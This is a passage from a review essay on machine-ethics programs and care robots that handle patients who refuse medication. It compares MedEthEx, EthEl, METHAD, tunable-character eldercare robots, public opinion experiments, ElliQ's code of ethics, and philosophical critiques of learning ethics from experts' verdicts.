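Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, went back to fixed weights. Their program scores each action from –1 to 1 on MedEthEx's three duties, multiplies the scores by 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence, and adds the products. Pontier and Hoorn chose these weights to reflect a consensus the Andersons had described, in which autonomy comes first and harm matters more than a lost benefit.

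One exception gives 2 extra points to any action with the highest possible autonomy score, so that a fully autonomous decision is never questioned.

They tested the program on six cases, with verdicts from Buchanan and Brock. Four are the cases used to train MedEthEx, and the fifth is the Andersons' example of a religious refusal with milder complications. In the sixth, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of irrational fear, perhaps because a relative died soon after taking a medicine. The totals below are calculated from the published weights and differ from the printed results by at most 0.04.

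| Case | Try again | Accept | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | –0.76 | Try again |
| Antibiotic, religious refusal | 0.76 | –0.26 (1.74 with the extra points) | Accept |
| Milder complications, religious refusal | 0.13 | 0.37 (2.37 with the extra points) | Accept |
| Virus, false rumor | –0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
| Cancer, denial | 0.13 | –0.13 | Try again |
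| Facial growth, depression | 0.02 | –0.02 | Try again |

All six choices match the ethicists' verdicts. The program would get the second case wrong without the extra points, and Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge that they needed this exception. They see the need for it as some confirmation of the Andersons' view that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate.

The exception avoids the difficulty with fixed weights. The program's scores are half of MedEthEx's, so its weights can be applied to all 18 possible refusals. On their own, the weights give the right answer in 14, the most that any fixed positive weights can achieve on that scale. The extra points correct three more by raising the autonomy differential for a fully autonomous refusal from 1.5 to 3.5, while the differential for a less autonomous one stays at 1. The ratio of 3.5 to 1 is the same as the 7 to 2 that made fixed weights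 work earlier.

The program still gets one of the 18 wrong. Suppose a patient believes a false rumor and refuses a drug that would prevent a mild complication but would not otherwise improve his life. Accepting his refusal scores 1 higher on autonomy, while trying again scores only 0.74 higher on nonmaleficence, so the program accepts. But according to the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn quote, any harm is enough reason to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous. To follow that consensus, they would have to weight nonmaleficence more heavily than autonomy. They tested only six cases, none of which reveals the problem.

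The decision in the facial growth case is also very close. If beneficence were weighted 0.49 instead of 0.52, the doctor would leave the man depressed.

Pontier and Hoorn themselves raise a further objection. A competent patient who asks for euthanasia would get the same scores as the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds, so the program would recommend granting the request. Many countries forbid euthanasia, and many people who would let a patient refuse a drug would not help him die. The three duties do not distinguish between respecting a refusal and carrying out a request.

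### METHAD

METHAD, a medical ethics advisor from the Technical University of Munich, recommends for or against a medical intervention in each case. It covers far more than refusals of treatment: Meier, Hein and colleagues (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022) trained it on cases including pregnancy, children's consent, advance directives, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support.

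The user enters 20 facts about the case into METHAD. Some concern how much the treatment could lengthen or shorten the patient's life, how much it could improve or worsen its quality, and how likely each effect is. MedEthEx had no separate entry for likelihood. METHAD also accepts four levels of decision-making capacity, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If the patient lacks capacity, it considers an advance directive or a relative who knows the patient's wishes. Like MedEthEx, it leaves out justice, because countries disagree about how to distribute care fairly.

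METHAD's method is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. A calculation runs as follows:

1. Each node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the weights of the connections. A negative weight means that more of one thing leads to less of another.
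2. An S-shaped function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.
3. The node passes this number on, and the process repeats until the values settle.
4. The output node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favor).

A genetic algorithm found the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the correct answers, combines them into new sets and occasionally changes some weights at random. Meier and colleagues chose this approach as a compromise. They thought logical rules like MedEthEx's would become long and convoluted with so many factors, while a large neural network would need far more cases and be hard to interpret.

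The 69 cases came from published casebooks. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely recommend. The team also made copies of cases with a single value changed, to help METHAD learn which facts mattered. They trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits and ten training runs for each.

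| Kind of case | Number of cases | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
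| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The 75 percent figure matters most because a doctor would use METHAD for new patients. An adviser that disagrees with ethicists in one new case out of four is not ready for a hospital, though the result is respectable for so few cases. The figure is also a rough measure, because any output of at least 0.5 counts as approval. METHAD is counted as wrong if it gives 0.45 where the ethicists gave 0.6, but as right if it gives 0.55 where they gave 1.

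METHAD's results are best for cases where patients refuse treatment, but these cases caused the most trouble at first. When a fully competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment, as a Jehovah's Witness might refuse a blood transfusion, the program's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high in favor of treatment. Meier and colleagues explain that in many training cases a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects was a strong reason to treat, so the program had difficulty learning that a patient's decision can override that reason.

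Pontier and Hoorn used extra points to handle the case of a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The Munich team instead added more case variations in which autonomy decides the outcome, and METHAD then gave the right answer. Its output first rises sharply because the treatment would help so much, then falls as the patient's capacity takes effect. The added examples don't guarantee that a still larger benefit won't outweigh the patient's decision, so they are less secure than a rule such as MedEthEx's first clause, which does guarantee this.

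METHAD's agreement on refusals was high, although refusals divided the ethicists in GenEth's test more than anything else. METHAD's data has only one answer for each case, so it can't be used to tell whether other ethicists would have disagreed. Meier and colleagues also regard a fully competent refusal as relatively uncontroversial because the law protects it. Refusals are harder when the patient is competent but confused or afraid.

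### The debate about METHAD

METHAD attracted far more discussion than most prototypes. The project's website, *METHAD*, lists 26 publications that comment on it.

*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) argues that a program like METHAD could make decisions more transparent. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them. If METHAD shows how much weight it gives to autonomy and a committee disagrees, the members have to explain why they would give autonomy more or less weight, whether or not METHAD is right.

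They are less hopeful about accuracy. A program can learn to detect lung cancer better than radiologists because its training data include early scans in which radiologists saw nothing but later tests found a tumor. No later test can show whether an ethics committee's verdict was right, so a program trained only on such verdicts can at best match the committees. Judging by its results on new cases, the 2022 version of METHAD fell short of even that.

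Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that combining verdicts from many committees could cancel out the mistakes of any one of them. This would work for mistakes that differ between committees, but not for a prejudice most committees share.

They also object that the training cases are rather obvious. Most people would agree to a painful emergency operation that will probably save an unconscious adult's life. It is much harder to decide whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. A program trained on the first kind of trade-off may not be reliable on the second. The same objection applies to MedEthEx, whose four training cases all had settled answers.

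Other commentators questioned the framework. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) compared METHAD with a model that considers an agent's intentions as well as the deed and its consequences. Klugman, a co-author of another commentary, told Relias Media in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* that a person trying to save a hospital money will notice when the policy starts killing patients, while an AI cannot check itself in this way. The example is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the decision, although it does not quite fit METHAD, which ignores costs and only advises.

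The team's reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022, as listed on PhilArchive), divides the commentaries into criticisms of how the team developed METHAD and doubts about whether anyone should use such a program. Meier told Relias Media that the team never meant to develop a product to replace human decisions. On its *METHAD* page, the Munich institute that hosted the work now describes the project as finished.

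*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* discusses a robot whose patient refuses medicine. It builds on an earlier system that converts ratings such as severity into labels from "very low" to "very high", then estimates the ethical risk by applying rules to those labels. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) check rules of this kind with fuzzy Petri nets, which are diagrams that trace how one rule leads to another. They illustrate the method with a medical case. MedEthEx would have benefited from a similar check, since its rule contradicts itself outside the refusal dilemma.

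### Robots with adjustable characters

The problem is different for eldercare robots because they have to act while the situation is still developing. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take a medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medicine. It can remind him again, record the missed dose for a care worker to read later, or alert the care worker immediately.

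The robot's fixed rules require it to follow the resident's instructions and to report a dose that he acknowledged but did not take. It may break a rule only if the most similar cases in its memory support doing so and the action suits its "character", which consists of three settings for how much it values autonomy, how much it values well-being and how much risk it accepts. An eldercare practitioner with more than ten years of experience supplied the judgments for these cases.

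The simulated resident never takes the medicine, however often the robot reminds him. When the medicine is a painkiller and he has not missed a dose before, robots with different characters behave differently:

| Character | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding him until the simulation ends |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds him again in two more rounds, then records the missed dose |
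| Moderate on all three settings | The same |
| Values well-being, accepts risk | Reminds him again in one more round, then alerts the care worker |

The practitioner also favored recording the dose. The first robot's behavior is the strangest, because it is supposed to give weight to the resident's freedom but disturbs him endlessly. It does this because it rates leaving him alone as too risky and alerting someone as too intrusive.

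If missing a medicine can be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots alert the care worker the first time the patient fails to take it, and the practitioner agreed with this. MedEthEx's rule would give similar answers for a refusal that is not fully autonomous, if the painkiller counts only as a small benefit. A quite different method therefore supports the Andersons' idea that the seriousness of a missed dose should determine when a robot reports it.

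Ramanayake and Nallur's scores also correct a fault in EthEl, which counted every reminder as equally intrusive. In their system, the first follow-up scores –0.1 for autonomy, the second –0.2, and so on. Alerting the care worker scores –0.7, so the seventh follow-up counts as equally intrusive.

Two ethicists rated each robot in six versions of the dilemma, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1, and only one is below 3. But Ramanayake and Nallur asked them to take account of the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so a high rating partly reflects how well the robot's behavior matched its settings. In one version, all four robots alerted the care worker immediately. The second ethicist gave 5 to the robot that valued well-being and 3 to the two that strongly valued autonomy, explaining that those two should have put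 autonomy first even against the practitioner's opinion.

Adjustable characters partly address Misselhorn's complaint that EthEl treats all patients alike. But Ramanayake and Nallur mostly imagine a care home choosing the settings, and two residents of the same home may want different ones. The settings would do more good if each resident could choose their own.

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) simulates a resident who tells a robot not to follow her into the bathroom. She stays for 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A robot that only follows rules waits outside even if she never comes out. One that adds up benefits and harms goes in only after a long delay. The rule-bending robot goes in after about 15 minutes, which could save her life if she has fallen.

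In another run she is fine but takes 20 minutes, so the robot intrudes unnecessarily. This would happen often, because about one ordinary visit in six lasts more than 15 minutes if the lengths of her visits follow a bell curve. A person would knock and ask whether she was all right, but the robot could only wait, go in or leave to charge its battery.

### Finding the relevant features

Most of these programs need someone to pick out the important facts first. MedEthEx's user has to judge whether a patient understands the decision, and METHAD's user has to fill in 20 values. If the form has no place for a fact, the program cannot use it. Meier and colleagues point out that without a question about lost quality of life, METHAD would learn to recommend any treatment that added enough time to a consenting patient's life, even if it added a year of excruciating pain.

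Large language models could in principle take over this step, because they can read a patient's notes as written. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that hardly any test whether models can do this. Almost all the papers use short descriptions in which the writer has already selected the relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1 percent. They count only one exception, a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that gives models a raw stream of information to search.

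A test question might read, "A patient refuses an antibiotic because his family is pressuring him." The hospital's real notes might run to 30 pages on blood pressure, meals and sleep, with one remark that his daughter answers every question for him. A model that gives the right advice on the test question may overlook that remark in the notes.

Clinical cases are only a small part of this research. The smallest set in the survey has eight medical ethics vignettes, which Balas and colleagues used in 2024 to have an expert panel evaluate GPT-4. Eight cases are too few to compare a model's performance on refusals, children's consent and futile treatment, while METHAD's 69 allow at least a preliminary comparison. Across the survey, 52 papers compare models' verdicts with a reference answer, which is also how the Andersons and the Munich team tested their programs.

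Two later tests included irrelevant details in their cases. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) used new scenarios to compare language models with members of the public and professional philosophers. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) described its conclusions as pessimistic and reached a more favorable one in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*.

Kilov and colleagues generated 1,000 short moral cases about personal, professional and wider social life. They then added distractions: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an earlier conversation on another subject. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distractions. A separate program measured how similar in meaning the two lists were.

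The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 across models for lists from unrelated cases, so the distractions left most of the content unchanged. But they often changed how many features a model listed. A much smaller model scored 0.61 or lower in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

This is encouraging, but a stable list can still be wrong. Kilov and colleagues note that a model giving the same generic answer to everything would look perfectly stable. They rely on earlier research for the claim that models identify the right features in the undistracted cases. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one compared models with people, while the later one compared each model with itself.

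An average can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them each match a feature on the second list with a score of 0.86. If the tenth has no real counterpart and scores only 0.61, the average is still 0.835. In the refusal dilemma, the tenth feature could be the cancer patient's belief that he is healthy. Without it, his refusal looks fully autonomous, and under MedEthEx's rule the doctor would accept it instead of trying again to change his mind.

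Sometimes the relevant fact is not in the notes, and the doctor has to ask for it. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information. MedEthEx cannot detect this, but its fixed questions prompt the health worker to ask.

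## Experiments with the public and observations of care robots in use

The verdicts behind these programs came from ethicists, casebooks and one eldercare practitioner. The patients and families who would have to live with the robots had little say in those verdicts. When researchers asked, people generally wanted a robot to remind a patient and perhaps try persuasion, but to give way if the patient still refused. They agreed much less about when it should tell somebody else, which is half of EthEl's task. The care robots now in use work differently from EthEl, so experience with them does not test EthEl's rule.

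### Persuading, insisting and using force

In early 2021, researchers at Iscte, a university in Lisbon, turned the dilemma into an online experiment with 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese. Each person read one version of a story set in 2035, in which a nurse called Lena looks after a woman at home. The woman has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains how the medicine affects the woman's immunity and stamina, then either respects the refusal or tells her she will have to take the medicine.

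The researchers varied whether Lena was a human or a robot, whether she stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the harms of not taking it, and whether she accepted the refusal. Between 60 and 72 people read each of the eight versions and rated Lena from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena does not accept it | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
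| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Partial eta squared measures the share of variation in ratings that one factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors. Lena's decision therefore had a large effect on ratings of warmth and very little on those of competence or trustworthiness.

Readers found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the refusal, and it made no significant difference whether she was a human or a robot. But Lena scored above the midpoint of 4 even when she insisted, so readers did not condemn her. They held the human nurse more responsible for her decision than the robot (4.44 against 3.30). The choice of message hardly mattered, except that when Lena stressed the benefits, readers trusted her more if she then insisted (5.54) than if she gave way (5.01).

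The experiment tests only part of the Andersons' rule. Both versions of Lena try to change the woman's mind, so the experiment compares accepting her refusal after a second attempt with never accepting it. MedEthEx never recommends the latter. The story also leaves out what the medicine treats and how dangerous it would be to miss it. It therefore cannot show whether the public agrees that a refusal should be challenged if it would cause any harm, but only if the loss is large when it would merely forgo a benefit. Comparing a version about a heart drug with one about a skin cream would have tested that.

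*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, used a harsher story. A doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force, although the nurse has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, again a human or a robot, either obeys or leaves the patient alone. In four experiments, participants rated the decision on ten items, each from 1 to 7.

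| Participants | What else varied | Effect of using force | Difference between human and robot in that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 268 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 0.17 | 0.06 |

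The last two columns again give partial eta squared. People judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human nurse who did the same, by 0.97 points in the first experiment and by 0.56 to 0.70 points in the next two. They judged a robot that respected the refusal about as favorably as a human nurse, or more favorably.

The Lisbon researchers found no such penalty for robots, perhaps because their robot, Lena, only talks. People may tolerate a stubborn robot as readily as a stubborn nurse but object more strongly to force from a robot than from a nurse. Nobody has compared stubborn robots with forceful ones in a single experiment, so the difference in results could also come from the samples or the questions.

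The Finnish team's results also show why public approval does not make a decision right. In Helsinki, participants rated the nurse lower if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although the story did not connect the death with the medicine and the nurse could not have foreseen it. In the second experiment, when the nurse had a record of mistakes, people preferred by 0.35 points that she obey the doctor and use force, though a patient's right to refuse surely does not depend on how competent the nurse is.

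EthEl neither insists nor uses force. The nurse in these stories never accepts the refusal and then tells a doctor, so they give no evidence about EthEl's reports, the most contentious thing it does. In a more relevant earlier survey, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, people's ratings of a care robot varied with whether it repeated a request or gave the medicine by force, and with how serious the patient's condition was. That gives some support to the Andersons' idea that a robot's persistence should depend on what is at stake.

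Few of the people in these experiments were patients. In the Lisbon sample, only 11.5 percent had ever needed healthcare assistance themselves. Laakasuo and colleagues therefore also interviewed 30 residents of nine care homes in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97, after reading them the story of a robot that uses force. The residents mostly reacted with fear and aversion. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who needed the most care objected slightly less and supposed they would get used to anything.

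The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because a human would violate the patient's wishes knowingly. Many others said they could at least ask a human for reasons, or have the nurse check the order with the doctor. The Andersons' programs can give a reason for each action, but that would address only part of the residents' concern, because EthEl cannot reconsider the doctor's entries when a patient disputes them.

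### Reminders and persistence

The European project ACCOMPANY developed a robot companion for older people living at home. Its researchers held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers. The groups discussed four invented cases. In one, Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers, likes the robot to remind her about her antibiotics but not about raising her leg, and she is not honest with her nurse about how much she moves.

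In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report the older people's views. All the groups tended to approve of a robot that helps people remember things such as medicine. Draper and colleagues suggest that a reminder usually helps people carry out their own plans, whereas people resent a machine that tries to change their character. This fits the Andersons' 2017 robot, which scored a reminder 0 for autonomy, better than it fits EthEl, which counted every reminder as an intrusion. But a single score for reminders does not fit even one patient, since Marie welcomes one reminder and resents another.

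Many of the older people also accepted some pressure. In another case, Frank, who is 89 and isolated, does not want to try an online fishing forum that his daughter has found. Participants thought she could have the robot show it to him a few times, and one suggested pretending to have pressed the wrong button. They were much less willing to let a robot make refusal impossible.

Some went further and argued that anyone who had agreed to have the robot ought to cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues conclude that a provider could take the robot away from someone who keeps refusing, but should not force that person to obey. Marie might then put up with reminders about her leg to keep a robot that fetches things for her. Draper and colleagues consider this a free choice if she understood the terms beforehand. That seems right if the robot is only a convenience. But if she could not manage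 at home without it, the threat of losing it would be the kind of outside pressure that makes a decision less than fully autonomous under the Andersons' definition.

Draper and colleagues also think people should take an older adult's clear refusal at face value, as they would a younger adult's, unless there is a special reason not to. But under its original rule, EthEl can issue reminders only by treating its patients' decisions as less than fully autonomous.

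For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home and held two group discussions. The planned robot would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. Everyone agreed that a resident's refusal should be final, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting it.

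This is close to the refusal dilemma, with therapy in place of medicine, and it suggests that professionals who favor trying again may be expressing their own views more than those of patients. With only five residents, the study is too small to establish how common either view is, but it gives some idea of how much persistence staff consider normal. One therapist said that they always try at least twice, and that whether they say a little more depends on whether the resident is still deciding. By comparison, EthEl issues 24 reminders in the story about Edith.

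Almost all these people were judging a robot they had never lived with. The ACCOMPANY participants came largely from the project's own user panels, so they may have been more open to robots than other people their age. But their opinions were probably more than first impressions. In *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (2024), older people discussed robots for medicines and other uses during a year of design work. Their views became more detailed but did not change overall, and intrusiveness and privacy remained among their main concerns.

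### Telling a nurse or the family

In the fourth ACCOMPANY case, Louis, who is 75, falls regularly and usually gets up by himself. He doesn't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him.

Participants thought Louis was entitled to try to stand up first. Most were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help, even when he could not get up. As with the Andersons' rule, the risk of harm justified telling someone. But the groups did not agree on how much risk was enough, which a programmer would need to know.

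*Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) compares the older people's views with those of carers. Jenkins and Draper were surprised that the older people were the group most willing to let a robot pass health information to professionals. One said that "otherwise there is no point having the robot doing these things". Others in the same groups called such monitoring unethical or compared it to Big Brother. A paid carer suggested that Marie and her nurse look at a printout of Marie's activity together, which would be gentler than having the robot contradict her in front of the nurse.

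Jenkins and Draper propose that older people decide in advance what the robot may report, and review the decision periodically. A patient could allow reports about a heart drug but not about sleeping pills, for example. This would remove much of the objection to EthEl's e-mails, and it would let the patient settle some of the conflicts between privacy and safety that EthEl resolves by calculation.

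Reporting by a robot also affects the carers. One paid carer feared a machine that someone could program "to turn against me". Relatives who normally keep notes for the nurse might feel that the robot had replaced them, especially if confidentiality meant that only the nurse saw its data. They might then do less, leaving the older person with worse care and less company.

The groups disagreed about the family's authority as well. Louis's daughters-in-law had taken away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. Participants largely thought the family should have consulted a doctor or nurse first. Several thought his sons should deal with such matters, even though the daughters-in-law did as much of the caring. Louis also gambles online, and some paid carers suspected that relatives who wanted to stop him were protecting their inheritance. Some of the older people thought the family's interest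 was legitimate, because his children would have to deal with any debts.

Professionals sometimes disagree with each other too. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. The groups reached similar decisions about an older adult who does not take a medicine despite a robot's reminders, but they disagreed about a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. The medical staff wanted it to stop filming as soon as the person asked, while the caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job. The team responded with a technical compromise that a program would not have found by only weighing privacy against safety: a system that analyzes the positions of a person's joints without storing the camera's pictures.

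### Robots now in use

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a companion for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. New York State began a pilot in 2022 and Washington State in 2024, and in 2026 Washington's Medicaid program started paying for ElliQ. It can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that ElliQ and the user negotiate goals for exercise and general wellness. A caregiver can suggest a goal, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. If the user connects ElliQ to health professionals, the professionals set some of the goals themselves, including instructions about medicines. A doctor can therefore have much the same role as EthEl's overseer, but only if the user invites them.

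The company's code of ethics also says that ElliQ will share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. EthEl reports a refusal when the possible harm is large enough, but under this code ElliQ can report one only if the user has permitted it. The code protects privacy better, but if a user who had given no permission stopped taking a vital medicine, ElliQ could not tell anyone. Many of the ACCOMPANY participants would probably have wanted an exception for serious danger.

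ElliQ's code of ethics is the most detailed public statement of ethics for any of the products discussed here, but it contains no explicit weighing of duties. It lists six principles, including honesty about being a machine, the user's wellbeing, and control over private data, but does not rank them. Its introduction makes the user's benefit "always paramount" and also lets the user's wishes guide every decision. These conflict when a user refuses a medicine that would help. A later passage says that the user's wishes should govern the robot's suggestions "when possible", without specifying when it is not possible. The code also does not specify what ElliQ should do after a user ignores a reminder. The Andersons' rule gives an answer in such a case that critics can check, although the answer may be wrong.

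*Building a companion* analyzes Intuition Robotics' documents, and two of its seven authors work for the company. The article is good evidence of what the designers intended, but not of how ElliQ behaves in people's homes or whether its users take their medicines more reliably. Berlinger and colleagues themselves note that long-term data on older people's use of AI tools do not yet exist.

In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes that reported the experiences of both residents and caregivers. Humanoid robots include Nao, the model the Andersons used. The review found that the robots could benefit residents but were less attentive than human caregivers. They could also add to caregivers' work and limit their freedom to care well, and they still needed caregivers to help run the sessions. By contrast,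 in the Andersons' imaginary day at an assisted-living home, EthEl moves among the residents by itself and finds a nurse only when it needs one.

The review barely covers medicine, partly because of how Yuan and colleagues searched. For studies published since 2018, which make up 13 of the 18 reviewed, they excluded records containing words that begin with "medic". This presumably kept out hospital research, but it would also have removed a trial of a robot that reminds residents about medication.

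Staff may not want a robot to handle medicines alone. The critical care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026) accepted robots only under supervision and were particularly cautious about letting them administer drugs. Their caution applies only loosely to EthEl, because intensive care is far more dangerous than a care home and giving a drug is a bigger step than reminding someone to take it.

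Automatic dispensers, which hand out packaged doses in people's homes, do a simpler job than any of these robots. *User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care* (2021) found only eleven relevant articles, six of them on patients' experiences. The studies examined, for example, whether people accept the devices and take their medicine. Such results can show that a dispenser is useful, but not that it should alert anyone about a missed dose. Few of the studies covered the views of health professionals, who would have to answer the alerts.

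### EthEl's assumptions in practice

EthEl assumes one competent patient. ACCOMPANY made nearly the same assumption, since its robot was for people without significant cognitive impairment, and participants often defended a character's choices by saying the character was of sound mind. Care homes cannot assume that every resident is competent. A caregiver told Zhong and Schmiedel that some residents cannot judge the danger of walking back to their rooms alone, and that "depending on the situation" safety has to come first. If a woman refuses once in the morning, when she is clear-headed, and again in the evening, when she is confused, EthEl treats both refusals the same way.

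Dementia also makes it harder to refuse the robot itself. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes a finding that older people with dementia did not know how to turn off Paro, a robot seal whose power switch is hidden between its tail fins. In *What helps, what hinders?* (2024), focus groups discussing a robot for group therapy for people with dementia said that participation needs to be voluntary and that staff need to treat refusals with respect. They also worried that having a hidden person operate the robot could deceive participants. EthEl's duties apply only once the robot is in the room, so they do not cover whether the patient agreed to have it there.

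EthEl's single overseer is also a simplification. Louis has a doctor, sons and daughters-in-law who may want different things, and an ElliQ user may have a caregiver who makes suggestions and a professional who gives instructions. Intuition Robotics had to consider whether a relative who pays for the robot gains a right to its data, and decided that the user should control the data. If EthEl's overseer were one of Louis's sons instead of a doctor, the program would calculate exactly as before, but Louis might object far more strongly to the reports.

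EthEl's clock works for a medicine whose effects a doctor can predict. It works less well for Marie's leg, because each hour without movement does little damage but many such hours add up. If the robot scores each missed walk separately as harmless, it will never tell the nurse that the ulcers are not healing. Louis's falls are difficult because most of them are harmless, and the robot can only find out which ones are serious by waiting to see whether he gets up.

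Finally, EthEl treats a refusal as a simple fact. The therapist who spoke of trying twice doubted that a robot could recognize the different ways a resident says no, and nurses and relatives in the other studies also relied on knowing the person. A resident who says "not today" may be tired, in pain, annoyed with the robot or firmly decided, and a good caregiver would respond differently to each.

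## Philosophical arguments about learning ethics from experts

From MedEthEx onward, the Andersons' programs followed rules learned from ethicists' verdicts, and philosophers have criticized this approach. Some would replace the verdicts with formal tests of consistency, or replace the list of duties with a single duty to promote welfare. Others doubt that any general rule can capture moral judgment, or think the person receiving care should decide which values count. This last objection is the hardest to answer in defense of EthEl, because none of the five facts a doctor enters concerns what the patient values.

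### Intuitions and formal tests

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim argue that a machine should not depend on moral intuitions. An intuition is not an argument, and experiments suggest that morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions. Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists' intuitions are more reliable. They also think it would be odd to develop driverless cars because human drivers make mistakes, but then make the cars rely on human moral judgment if that is unreliable too.

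The weakest part of Hooker and Kim's argument is the claim that ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's. In a footnote, they admit that the review they cite compares ethicists' behavior with their beliefs and does not study their intuitions. They reason that if people act on their intuitions, and ethicists behave no better than others, then ethicists' intuitions are no better either. But people can have sound intuitions and fail to act on them, just as a doctor who smokes can give sound advice about smoking.

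Hooker and Kim also object to putting a number on autonomy. In their example, a company can raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 people each gain one point of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must be scored at –10,001 to outweigh the total, but if only one shareholder gains, –2 is enough. Yet the wrong done to her surely doesn't depend on how many people profit from it.

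This is a good objection to W.D., which added up scores, but not to the rule that MedEthEx learned. Under that rule's first clause, an autonomy differential of at least 3 decides the case, whatever the other duties favor. If leaving the manager alone scores +2 for autonomy and imprisoning her scores –2, the differential is 4, and no number of shareholders can change the result. The example also depends on readers' intuition, before they apply any theory, that imprisoning her is wrong.

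Hooker and Kim's alternative draws on deontology, the tradition in ethics that judges actions by rules of duty. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action follows a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". An ethical plan has to pass three tests:

1. The person can rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. Someone who steals a watch because the shop is careless fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same.
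2. The plan does not interfere with other people's plans, unless those plans are incoherent or unethical.
3. The person can rationally believe that the plan produces at least as much total welfare as any other plan that passes the first two tests.

The conditions must also be the person's real reasons, stated as generally as possible. Otherwise an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting could pass the first test by describing the situation so narrowly that it hardly ever occurs.

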